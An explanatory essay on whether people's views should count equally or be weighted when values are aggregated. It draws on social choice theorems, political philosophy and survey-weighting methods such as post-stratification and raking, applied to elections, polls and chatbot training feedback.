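# Equal or weighted votes when human values are aggregated

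## What a vote, a sample and a weight are

Aggregating values means combining many people's views about what is good, right or acceptable into one answer. Elections do this, as do citizens' assemblies, opinion surveys on questions such as assisted dying, and companies that collect ratings from thousands of people to train a chatbot. Each needs a rule for how much one person counts, and the usual rule is that everybody counts the same. People have proposed departing from this rule for very different reasons, but the resulting rules can look identical when written down.

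Social choice theory is the general study of such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and its modern form to the economist Kenneth Arrow in the 1950s. The theory's basic object is the aggregation rule, a function that takes one input from each individual and returns one collective output. Examples include majority rule and dictatorship, in which the output is whatever one fixed person wants.

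### What people put in

People can give input in many forms besides votes for candidates. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists rankings of options, approvals, grades, judgments about whether a proposition is true, and probabilities. A developer can also ask people for a "constitution", a written list of principles that the system should follow, instead of asking which of two chatbot replies they prefer. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) evaluated language models with a 75-clause constitution that came from a representative panel of Americans. Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating principles as the voters, with each principle supplying one ranking of the options, which again raises the question of how much each should count.

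A distinction between interests and moral judgments matters more here than the format. A landlord may expect to lose money from rent control and still think it right. Her interest points one way and her moral judgment the other, and a ballot paper records only whichever of them moved her. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, separates three problems accordingly. Interest aggregation combines facts about how well off each person would be. The design of voting rules takes people's rankings as they come, whether self-interest or moral conviction lies behind them. Moral aggregation combines impartial preferences about what would be morally better. (Adler's own concern is a theory on which moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisors would prefer, so that someone has to say what the facts are when the advisors disagree.)

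Reasons for unequal weights tend to fit one kind of input better than another. If a person has a great deal to lose, that is a natural reason to give her interests more weight, but a much less obvious reason to trust her judgment about what is right. Skill at moral reasoning may make someone's judgment more reliable, but it does not make her welfare more important.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

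Anyone who builds such a procedure faces three decisions, which Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

Standing is the question of who is included. Most elections exclude children, and about a quarter of living humans are under 15. Excluding them can change the result, because young people and their elders disagree on some moral questions. Baum's example is the acceptance of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. Some democracies also exclude convicted felons. Nearly every procedure leaves out animals and future generations, who may vastly outnumber the living.

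Measurement is how the procedure determines what the included people think. It can use ballots, purchases, questionnaires or observed behaviour, and these may give different results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses against present ones. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6 percent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. Some of the spread came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it apparently came from the method of measurement. The method can also change the result for a single person. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to favour speed if a researcher records her driving, but restraint if the researcher asks her how people ought to drive.

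Aggregation turns the separate views into a collective one. The result depends on the voting method as well as on how much each person counts. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. A third method, ranked pairs, puts B first. All three methods count every voter equally, so equal votes do not by themselves determine the winner.

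Weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a group of persistent users soon taught it obscenities. In Baum's terms, the design gave the most say to whoever interacted most. He suggests that one vote per person might have worked better, though nobody ran that comparison.

Baum mainly argues that designers must make these decisions at the start and cannot leave them to the procedure. A vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A common reason for consulting the public is that the programmers of a powerful AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, wrote. Baum answers that aggregation can reduce the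 programmers' influence but not remove it, because they still decide who counts, how to ask, and how to add up the replies. That seems right, and it applies to pollsters and constitution-writers as much as to programmers, but it does not make every way of deciding these matters equally arbitrary.

### A sample of 100 people

Few procedures collect answers from everyone with standing. The people whose values the result should represent are the *target population*, and those who answer are a sample of it. In a *representative sample*, the views in question are about as common as they are in the target population. A sample can match the population in age, sex and schooling and still be unrepresentative if the people who agreed to answer think differently from those who refused.

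Suppose 100 people say whether they approve of a policy. Seventy are graduates, and 60 percent of them approve. The other 30 are not graduates, and 30 percent of them approve. Only 40 percent of the target population are graduates.

| Group | Respondents | Approve | Do not approve | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70 | 42 | 28 | 40% |
| Non-graduates | 30 | 9 | 21 | 60% |
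| All | 100 | 51 | 49 | 100% |

When each respondent counts once, 51 of 100 approve, a bare majority. Graduates, the group that likes the policy more, are far more common in the sample than in the population.

A *weight* is a number that scales one respondent's answer up or down. Write *a* = 1 for a respondent who approves and *a* = 0 for one who does not, and let *w* be the respondent's weight. Weighted approval is then

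(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If every weight is 1, the formula gives 51/100 again. Doubling every weight changes nothing, because only the ratios between weights matter. If everyone within a group has the same weight, the result lies between 30 percent (only non-graduates count) and 60 percent (only graduates count), and it rises as weight shifts towards graduates. Later sections apply different weights to this table for different reasons.

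### Corrective and privileging weights

Suppose someone now counts each non-graduate twice. They might do this because too few non-graduates answered, so each one has to represent more people. They might instead do it because the policy would cost non-graduates twice as much, and they believe people with more to lose should have more say. The weights and the resulting percentage are the same in both cases.

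A *corrective weight* scales answers to make up for uneven sampling, so that the sample matches the target population, in which everybody counts equally. A *privileging weight* deliberately gives some members of the target population more say. One way to tell them apart is to consider what would happen if the researcher got an answer from every member of the target population. The corrective weights would all become 1, because there would be nothing left to correct, but the privileging weights would stay the same.

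The standard use of corrective weights is uncontroversial. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, give the example of poverty in the United States in 1967, which official statistics put at 13 percent. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began in 1968, deliberately included too many low-income households in order to learn more about them, and its raw data give a poverty rate of 26 percent. Weighting each household by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a household twice as likely to be selected counts half as much, lowers the estimate to 12 percent. This doesn't rob poor households of a voice, because the weights only undo a distortion that the survey's designers introduced.

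Sana and colleagues apply a corrective weight to moral and social preferences. Developers commonly train chatbots on the choices of paid raters, but the available raters usually include too many people from some demographic groups and too few from others. One of the two schemes Sana and colleagues propose keeps all the raters and weights each by the chance that a lottery with demographic quotas would have picked them for a panel. A rater from an underrepresented group would have a better chance of being picked and so counts for more. Weights of this kind roughly recovered a population's poverty rate, but whether they can recover its views on moral questions is a harder empirical question.

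As grounds for privileging weights, Conitzer and colleagues mention that more experienced or more highly rated evaluators might deserve more weight, and that evaluators who are influenced by others might deserve less because their answers are not fully independent evidence. Discounting the answer of someone who copies a neighbour's opinion makes sense only if the aim is to find the right answer, with opinions as evidence for it. She may judge no worse than the neighbour does, but counting both answers in full could count the same evidence twice. If the aim is to report what the population thinks, discounting her answer privileges other people, because she is a member of the population and the opinion is now hers.

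So we cannot judge a weight from its size. Solon and colleagues complain that accomplished economists weight their data without a clear account of why, and find that most of the confusion goes away once they state the motive. They had statistical motives in mind, but the advice applies here too, because different facts would count against each kind of weight. Better census figures could show that a corrective weight is wrong. The claim that people with more at stake, or with better judgment, deserve more votes needs a moral argument, which no census could supply, and usually also a way to identify those people.

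Leaving the weights out is not neutral either. In the table, graduates have 70 percent of the say in the unweighted figure of 51 percent, although they make up 40 percent of the population. Nobody intended to privilege them, but the result is the same as if it had been deliberate.

### Anonymity and the four positions

Social choice theorists express the idea of equal votes as a condition called *anonymity*: if two voters swap ballots before handing them in, the result stays the same. More formally, the result depends on which ballots there are and not on who cast them, so any reshuffling of the same ballots among the same people leads to the same outcome. Anonymity is one of the conditions from which Kenneth May derived majority rule in 1952. It excludes dictatorship and, as Conitzer and colleagues note, any voting in which some votes count for more than others. (Weights that differ on paper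 but never affect the outcome are harmless. If three voters have weights of 3, 2 and 2, any two of them still outvote the third.)

Corrective weights break anonymity among the 100 respondents to approximate the result of an anonymous vote in the whole target population. Suppose a graduate who approves swaps answers with a non-graduate who does not. Without weights, the total remains 51. If non-graduates carry more weight, approval rises, because the approving answer now comes from someone with more weight. The objection that corrective weights violate "one person, one vote" applies a rule for the electorate to the sample. Privileging weights break anonymity in the electorate itself, and their defenders have to say why that is acceptable.

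There are four main positions on how much each person should count. Defenders of equal votes hold that each member of the target population should count once, whatever their schooling, stake or wisdom. Defenders of corrective weights usually agree, but add that an unrepresentative sample must be adjusted to achieve this, for instance by post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A third position would set weights to match a deliberately chosen population, such as the users of a product or the citizens of one country, or according to how much each person stands to gain or lose. A fourth would give more votes to people who judge moral questions better, as in plural voting, where everyone has a vote and some people have several.

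## The case for equal votes

The simplest argument for equal votes is the anonymity condition, which says that a result should depend on what people think and not on who they are. Defenders of equality also appeal to voters' standing and to the group's chance of getting the answer right. These arguments hold under different conditions, so it matters which one a defender relies on.

### May's theorem

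May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, x and y. Each member prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and a rule turns these preferences into a verdict: x, y or a tie. May proved that exactly one rule meets four conditions, which Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out in slides on the proof:

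- Decisiveness: every combination of preferences leads to exactly one verdict.
- Anonymity (Hansen's word is "egalitarian"): reshuffling the same preferences among the members leaves the verdict unchanged.
- Neutrality: if all the members reverse their preferences, the verdict reverses too, so the rule favours neither option.
- Positive responsiveness: if the verdict is x or a tie, and one member moves towards x while the others stay put, the verdict is then x.

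The rule is simple majority. By anonymity, only the numbers on each side matter. Suppose five people prefer x, five prefer y, and the verdict is x. If all ten changed sides, neutrality would require the verdict y. But the count would still be five against five, so anonymity would require x again. Since the rule cannot give both verdicts, an even split has to be a tie. If an eleventh person, indifferent until then, comes to prefer x, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a verdict for x, and the verdict stays x as more people come to prefer it. The same reasoning works for y.

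Hansen also gives a rule for each condition that violates it but satisfies the other three. For example, requiring a two-thirds majority for x violates only neutrality, and counting one person's vote twice violates only anonymity. A weighted vote can therefore be decisive, even-handed between the options and responsive to everyone who takes part. Only the theorem's anonymity condition excludes it, and May assumed that condition without proving it. Someone who thinks certain people deserve double votes can reject anonymity and accept the other three conditions.

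The theorem also does not cover choices among three or more options. May thought that a group could choose from a longer list by comparing the options in pairs. Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, and a group can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. With more than two options, many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

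If two people differ only in their names, nobody has a reason to count one of them twice. The burden of proof is therefore on defenders of unequal votes, who have to point to a difference between people and explain why it matters.

### Political equality

Some philosophers think no such difference would be enough. Estlund observes that people who defend democracy for reasons other than its results often speak of a right to equal power over political outcomes.

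The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starts from the fact that people who have thought honestly about justice still disagree but need one law. Majority voting gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less. Giving a professor two votes would require deciding that her opinion about justice is worth more than a bus driver's, which people also disagree about.

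Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people's ideas of justice lean towards their own interests and the kind of life they know, usually without their noticing. If one group has more say, the common rules will lean its way. The others can see this and reasonably conclude that their society takes their interests less seriously. Christiano holds that justice requires people to be able to see that their society treats them as equals. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) answers a challenge about what kind of group democratic principles apply to. This is the problem of standing again, because an argument for equality among the members of a group does not determine who the members are.

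Niko Kolodny (2023) objects to unequal power by appealing to "claims against inferiority", meaning that nobody should stand above or below anybody else. On this view, a double vote is objectionable because it places its owner above others by giving her more control over rules that bind everyone, even if she uses it kindly and nobody takes offence. In the earlier paper *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that the case for democracy is primarily that it avoids insult or gives people what they want.

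An obvious difficulty is that ministers and judges already have far more power than other citizens. The usual answer is that they hold office on terms that equal voters can change. (Judges with life tenure make this answer less comfortable.)

These arguments are about power, which limits where they apply. A pollster who doubles the weight of one respondent's answer gives that respondent no power over others, because the estimate binds no one. A chatbot's training data falls somewhere between a poll and an election. Nobody has to use the chatbot, but the people who rate its answers influence what many others will read. Yudkowsky's remark that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else is most persuasive for the kind of system he had in mind, one powerful enough to shape everybody's future. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) makes the related claim that the developers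 of advanced AI represent the interests of all future humans and should be transparent about their work. This makes them trustees rather than voters with a larger share.

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether anonymity should apply to feedback given to AI systems as it does to elections, and leave the question open. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, doubt that the requirement is meaningful there. They argue that an AI system affects some people more than others, so people may deserve different consideration, and that a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity. The second point is correct, but it shows only that anonymity is not enough. An election that always returned the same winner would be anonymous too, and May's other conditions exclude it. The first point is the argument for weighting by stakes, which requires some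 way of telling who has more at stake. Bachmann and colleagues also recognise that the importance of different groups may vary from one stage of development to the next. They want people to settle those weights democratically, for instance through a council that is advised by experts and whose members would presumably have one vote each.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Votes can also serve as evidence. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each voter picks it with probability *p*, and that the voters make their mistakes independently of one another. For an odd number *n* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

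C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking *k* people out of *n*. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if *p* is above one half, this chance rises towards certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards zero.

| Number of voters | Majority right when each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right when each voter is right 40% of the time |
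|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

So 101 rather mediocre judges, each right 60 percent of the time, together outperform almost any single expert.

The same assumptions explain why the votes should be equal when nothing distinguishes the voters' reliability. Suppose *k* of *n* voters choose x. If x is correct, the probability of exactly these ballots is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If y is correct, it is pⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives

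(p / (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

When *p* is above one half, this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when *k* is more than half of *n*. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and a mistake either way would be equally bad, the best choice is the answer with more votes, whoever cast them. Unequal weights cannot improve accuracy here and can reduce it. For example, giving one of three voters three votes lets her decide alone, and the group's accuracy drops from 65 percent to 60.

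The voters need not really be equally reliable. If some are better than others but nobody can tell which, each has the same chance of being right as far as anyone knows, and the calculation stands. (If somebody could tell, unequal weights would do better, which is where the case for better judges begins.)

It is harder to say how much of this applies to moral questions. The argument assumes that there is a correct answer and that voters find it more often than by chance, yet majorities have at times accepted slavery. It also assumes that voters err independently. If 101 people take their opinions from three newspapers, with about a third following each, the group amounts to three voters and is right 65 percent of the time instead of 98. A prejudice that a whole society shares violates the assumptions of both accuracy and independence, because it leads people to the same wrong answer.

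The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that any actual moral majority is right. Conitzer and colleagues claim, more modestly, that diverse input should make AI feedback more accurate on questions of truthfulness, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. I think a defender of equality could reasonably say that the result about weights is sturdier than the result about accuracy, because it requires voters to do better than chance but not by any particular margin.

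### When equality is the default

Together, these arguments make equal votes the natural starting point when the sample is representative, the people in it have comparable stakes, and there is no agreed measure of competence. The earlier sample of 100 people is not representative because it has too many graduates.

Stakes are comparable when a decision affects people in roughly the same way. In a vote on a town's bus timetable, stakes differ a lot if a tenth of the residents have no other way of getting to work.

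A competence test is not enough to justify unequal votes, because the people who fail it can dispute what it measures. Those who failed an examination in moral philosophy, for example, could deny that it measured good moral judgment, and they would be the ones losing votes. A test that the losers also accepted would remove Waldron's difficulty, or much of it. It would not answer Kolodny's objection, because the people with more votes would still stand above the rest. Kolodny's argument supports equal votes even in groups that can measure competence. The arguments from symmetry and from Condorcet's theorem are weaker in this respect, since they no longer support equal votes once somebody finds a relevant difference between voters and a way to detect it.

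### Majorities that always win

Equal votes do not ensure that people get their way equally often. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters gives the example of people who rate chatbot replies, 60 percent of whom dislike emojis while 40 percent enjoy them. If a standard voting rule decides each prompt separately, the majority wins every time, and the combined ratings always favor replies without emojis. The same arithmetic applies to more serious disagreements, such as those about religion or the treatment of animals.

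Averaging looks like a remedy, since every opinion moves an average a little. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined such a proposal in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. The Moral Machine project had asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers then suggested describing each respondent by a list of numbers, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the victims' age. Multiplying each feature by its number and adding the results gives that respondent's score for the outcome. The car would follow the average of all the lists, with each respondent counted once.

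Feffer and colleagues model a population of two groups, each of whose members all agree with one another. They measure disagreement by the angle between the groups' lists. At 0 degrees the groups rank all outcomes alike, and at 180 degrees they rank them in opposite orders. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows with the angle. Their geometry implies that a 40 percent minority wins about 39 percent of disputes at 60 degrees, 37 percent at 90 degrees and 26 percent at 150 degrees.

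Exaggeration makes matters worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can adjust its own report so that the average exactly matches what the majority really wants. So if the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Such a point does not always exist, and for a 40 percent minority it disappears once the angle reaches about 138 degrees. Real groups are less uniform than this, and few survey respondents know enough about the others to exaggerate so precisely. Honest reporting is probably the better model for the data researchers have collected, and under honest reporting the shortfall is small unless the groups are far apart.

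Under majority rule, giving the minority extra votes works badly. Suppose the emoji example has 100 raters, and each of the 40 who like emojis gets 1.4 votes. Together they have 56 votes against 60 and lose every time. With 1.6 votes each, they have 64 and win every time. No weight gives them about 40 percent of the decisions. The problem comes from deciding each case separately by majority, and a different rule can fix it while keeping votes equal.

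### Proportional rules and lotteries

Peters proposes rules that keep track of how often each person has got their way. One is Phragmén's rule, devised in 1894 for parliamentary elections. In one version, each decision carries a load of 1, split equally among its supporters, and the rule picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest total load per person. In the emoji example, the majority wins the first prompt, and each of its members takes on a load of 1/60. A second win would raise that to 2/60, while a first win for the minority would give each of its members the smaller load of 1/40, so the minority wins the second prompt. Over five prompts, the majority wins three and the minority two.

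The rule still satisfies anonymity, meaning that the decisions would be the same if two raters swapped their whole records. Peters also reports a general guarantee that if 30 percent of the voters can agree on at least one option in every round, they approve of the decision in at least 30 percent of the rounds.

Preliminary evidence suggests that proportional voting rules can work on moral judgments. Peters and two co-authors trained a model of each participant's preferences on Moral Machine data and used the models to vote on new cases. Proportional rules led to decisions that reflected several perspectives, while a Borda-style rule like the one in the earlier research led to majoritarian decisions. To use proportional rules for chatbots, developers would first need datasets that record which rater gave which answer, and Peters warns that the proportionality may be lost later in training.

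A simpler method is a lottery that picks one person at random and follows her preferences. Economists call this random dictatorship, although everyone has the same chance of being picked. A 40 percent minority gets its way 40 percent of the time on average, and nobody gains by lying, since any answer may be the one that decides the outcome. Feffer and colleagues also report the standard complaints that the method leaves too much to chance and disregards everyone except the person picked. These complaints are serious when a society makes one momentous choice, but much less so when a system makes millions of small ones.

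Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, approximate this lottery with less information. Developers often ask raters only which of two replies they prefer, so nobody knows what each rater would put first overall. The method, *population-proportional alignment*, has three steps:

1. For each option, find the share of people who prefer it to each rival.
2. Keep the smallest of these shares. People who rank an option first prefer it to every rival, so their share of the population cannot be larger than this number.
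3. Choose among the options at random, with probabilities proportional to the numbers kept.

With two options and a 60/40 split, the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. With more options, different voting methods can produce different winners, as three methods did for the 23 voters in the earlier example.

| Option | Voters who rank it first | Smallest number who prefer it to a rival | Probability of being chosen |
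|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (35%) | 8 | 28% |
| B | 9 (39%) | 11 | 38% |
| C | 6 (26%) | 10 | 34% |

The match is imperfect, since A receives about 79 percent of its proper share and C receives more than its share. Some error is unavoidable, because two populations can give identical answers to every pairwise question and still differ in their first choices. The method does limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with a share *w* of the population can raise the probability of its favourite option to at most (w + 1)/2. For a 40 percent group that limit is 70 percent, which is not very tight, though the limit is often lower in practice.

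Kim and colleagues tested population-proportional alignment on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Two standard methods of learning from preferences did well by majority standards. People preferred these methods' choices to a film picked at random about 78 and 77 percent of the time. But both methods gave no chance of selection to at least one film that some people ranked first. Under population-proportional alignment, people preferred the chosen film 60 percent of the time, but every film that some people ranked first had at least 49 percent of its proportional chance of selection. The evidence for language models is weaker, because the preferences came from simulated raters or another language model, and the improvement over standard training ranged from clear to very slight.

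This notion of proportionality doesn't count lower choices, so it gives no credit to a compromise that everyone ranks second. It also conflicts with majority rule, because no method can both guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share and always choose an option that beats each rival head to head. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that moves the result gradually from proportional towards majoritarian.

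Which of these is better depends on what the votes are for. If people's values simply differ, dividing the decisions among them seems fair. If a question has a correct answer and most voters are likely to find it, giving the minority its share means sometimes deliberately choosing the wrong answer. Peters similarly concedes that one might expect majoritarian rules to be more accurate on factual errors in chatbot replies. Proportional rules also need a series of decisions to divide. If a country votes only once on whether to permit assisted dying, the minority has to rely on rights that no majority can vote away, or on changing people's minds.

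For repeated choices about values, though, the reply to the objection succeeds, because a minority can get its share without anyone receiving an extra vote. But this does not settle what the share should be a share of. Bachmann and colleagues describe proportionality as a guarantee that a group that makes up a given percentage of stakeholders, "appropriately weighted", can influence at least that percentage of decisions. A fair lottery among the 100 respondents in the earlier sample would still pick a graduate 70 percent of the time.

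## Weights that correct an unrepresentative sample

Graduates dominate that sample because the researchers reached more of them or because more of them agreed to answer. Neither justifies giving anyone extra votes, which corrective weights are meant to remove.

Verba (1996), in *The Citizen as Respondent*, made the egalitarian case for surveys to American political scientists. Taking part in politics requires resources that some people have more of than others, so governments hear a biased version of what the public wants. A survey comes closer to equal consideration because answering it requires almost nothing of the respondent. But the researcher still has to reach people and persuade them to reply.

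Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a paper on weighting software from Meta, distinguish three ways a sample can become unrepresentative. The list from which researchers draw names may omit part of the population, the draw itself may be uneven, and some of the people drawn may not respond. A larger sample reduces only the chance error in the draw. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* sent a poll on the American presidential election to 10 million people and got about 2.4 million answers. The magazine predicted a decisive defeat for Franklin Roosevelt, who won by a landslide. It had taken names from its own readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which left out many poorer voters, and people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

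### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

The simplest correction applies when researchers know each person's chance of being in the sample. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general form of the method that corrected the poverty figures, which is to weight each answer by the inverse of that chance. If person *i* has a chance πᵢ of inclusion, her weight is 1/πᵢ. Averaged over all the samples that the researchers might have drawn, her answer *a*ᵢ then contributes

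πᵢ × (*a*ᵢ/πᵢ) = *a*ᵢ,

which is what it would contribute if everybody answered.

Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, describes a telephone survey of New York families that gave less weight to households that were more likely to be called. Households with several phone lines had a weight of 1/2, those with one line had a weight of 1, and those with intermittent service had a weight of 2.

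The method is less reliable when people can refuse, because the chance of inclusion is then the chance of selection multiplied by the chance of answering, which nobody knows. Suppose a survey picks households at random and interviews one adult in each. Someone who shares a home with three other adults has a quarter of the chance of being selected that someone living alone has, so her weight should be 4. Gelman reports that in practice such weights give large households too much influence, presumably because interviewers more often find somebody at home there. Weights close to the square root of the number of adults, 2 in this case, fit the population better.

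When a person's chance of responding is unknown, researchers can estimate it by comparing respondents with the population and modelling how the chance varies with traits such as age and education. They then weight each respondent by the inverse of the estimated chance. The result depends on the model, and a few respondents with very low estimated chances can receive enormous weights.

### Post-stratification

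Another approach starts from the population's known composition. *Post-stratification* divides the sample into groups, which statisticians call cells, and gives every member of a cell the weight

(cell's share of the population) / (cell's share of the sample).

In the 100-person sample, graduates get 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and non-graduates get 0.6/0.3, which is 2.

| Group | Respondents | Weight | Respondents after weighting | Approvals after weighting |
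|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70 | 0.57 | 40 | 24 |
| Non-graduates | 30 | 2 | 60 | 18 |
| All | 100 | | 100 | 42 |

After weighting, approval falls from 51 to 42 percent, and a narrow majority for the policy becomes a clear majority against it. The respondents' answers are the same, but graduates no longer have the extra influence that the uneven sample gave them.

This is closely related to weighting by the chance of inclusion. If the target population has 4,000 graduates and 6,000 non-graduates, the 70 graduates who answered are 1.75 percent of their group, and the 30 non-graduates are 0.5 percent of theirs. Using the inverses of these rates as weights gives about 57 for graduates and 200 for non-graduates. Both are 100 times the weights in the table, and since only the ratio between weights matters, the result is again 42 percent.

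A weight of this sort describes the sample, not the person. Gelman cites seven polls that CBS carried out in the week before the 1988 presidential election, with identical designs and the same target population. The weighting factor for men, relative to 1 for women, ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because different numbers of men answered. A man would have counted for less in any of these polls if more men had answered. Defenders of extra votes for wise or heavily affected people cannot say the same of those votes, which are supposed to reflect something about the voters.

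### Raking to several totals

Samples usually differ from the population in more than education, and the number of cells grows quickly as characteristics are added. In *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021) used a Pew Research Center poll of 2,062 respondents from the 2016 presidential campaign and considered eight characteristics, including education, income, religion and region. These produced 12,347 combinations. The combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population, so post-stratifying on all eight was impossible.

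*Raking* avoids this problem by matching the total for each characteristic separately. It post-stratifies on one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the weights stabilize. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) cites Pew as saying that many public pollsters use raking as their standard method.

Suppose that half the target population is under 45, as are 40 of the 70 graduates and 10 of the 30 non-graduates in the sample. The sample already matches the population in age, but correcting for education makes the ages no longer match, because most of the young respondents are graduates.

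| Step | Graduates' share of the weight | Under-45s' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 70% | 50% |
| Match education | 40% | 42.9% |
| Match age | 41.7% | 50% |
| Match education again | 40% | 49.6% |

After three steps both shares are within half a point of their targets, and another round or two would remove most of the remaining gap.

Raking can leave combinations of characteristics in the wrong proportions. *Bayes-raking* (2019) explains that it keeps the sample's own pattern of association between characteristics. If young non-graduates are scarcer in the sample than the totals for age and education would explain, they remain too scarce after raking. This may have mattered in 2016, when many state polls in the Upper Midwest picked the wrong winner. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite an earlier review that attributed part of the error to polls not properly adjusting for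 education among white voters, particularly in the Midwest. Their method matches the total for each characteristic exactly and the combinations approximately, giving priority to simpler combinations.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Another method, *multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP), first fits a statistical model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics, and uses it to estimate the average answer in each cell. The more respondents a cell has, the more its estimate depends on their answers and the less it depends on the general pattern among similar people. MRP then multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's share of the population and adds the results.

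As a simplified example, suppose the general pattern for a cell is 42 percent approval and counts as much as 10 respondents. If the cell's only respondent approves, the estimate is (1 + 10 × 0.42)/11, or about 47 percent, compared with 100 percent under ordinary post-stratification. If 90 of 100 respondents in the cell approve, the estimate is about 86 percent, close to the observed 90 percent.

MRP therefore handles small cells much better than plain weights do. However, each question needs its own model, whereas one set of weights serves a whole questionnaire, and MRP pulls its estimates for small groups towards those for everyone else. This pull matters more when the subject is moral views. A religious minority with few members in the sample and very unusual convictions will appear more conventional than it is, unless the model includes a characteristic that identifies it. The estimate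 for the whole population may well improve, but the estimate for the minority will partly reflect other people's answers.

### The price in precision

Weighted samples usually behave like smaller ones. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, proposed the standard measure, the *effective sample size*:

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

In the example, the weights add up to 100, so the numerator is 100², or 10,000. The squared weights add up to 70 × 0.57² + 30 × 2², or about 143. Dividing 10,000 by 143 gives an effective sample size of about 70. The weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one from a random sample of 70 people, and the usual margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to about 12.

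Weighting causes a similar loss of precision in commercial polls. The polling company Morning Consult (2024) reported a survey of 1,699 people in Pennsylvania in which weighting multiplied the variance by 1.38, leaving an effective sample of about 1,230.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. When they are related, the formula can overstate the loss of precision, as Little and Vartivarian (2005) show in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* If opinions differ between cells, fixing each cell's share removes the chance variation in how many people from each cell happened to answer. In the example, calculating the error from the two groups separately gives an effective sample of about 79. Weighting can even make an estimate more precise than it was without weights, if the cells predict opinions well and response rates hardly differ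 between them.

### The 2016 Daybreak poll

Large weights caused a public argument in 2016. The University of Southern California ran a daily presidential poll, called Daybreak, for the *Los Angeles Times* with a panel of about 3,000 people. It generally showed Donald Trump ahead when other polls showed Hillary Clinton ahead. Nate Cohn's *How One 19-Year-Old Illinois Man Is Distorting National Polling Averages*, in The New York Times, drew attention to one panelist, a young black man who supported Trump. FlowingData's *how one man shifts national polls* (2016) reports that he sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average respondent and 300 times as much as the respondent with the least weight. Cohn estimated that he could improve Trump's margin by a point on his own, which is plausible because 30 shares out of 3,000 are 1 percent of the total.

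His weight came from raking to very small groups. *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (Meijer, 2016) lists twelve combinations of sex and age among the targets, including men aged 18 to 21, who made up about 3.5 percent of adult citizens. The poll also matched race, education, household size, income and recalled vote in 2012. Young black men were scarce in the panel, so the procedure gave the few it had large weights to represent the rest.

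Many pollsters would have *trimmed* his weight, that is, capped it at some maximum. Morning Consult, for example, trims weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Capping the non-graduates' weight at 1.5 in the 100-person sample raises the effective sample size from 70 to 80. It also moves approval from 42 to 44 percent, because non-graduates now have 53 percent of the total weight instead of 60. Trimming therefore makes the estimate steadier but restores some of the inequality that the weights removed. Meijer chose not to trim, accepting larger random errors in return for less bias and a program that ran reliably every night.

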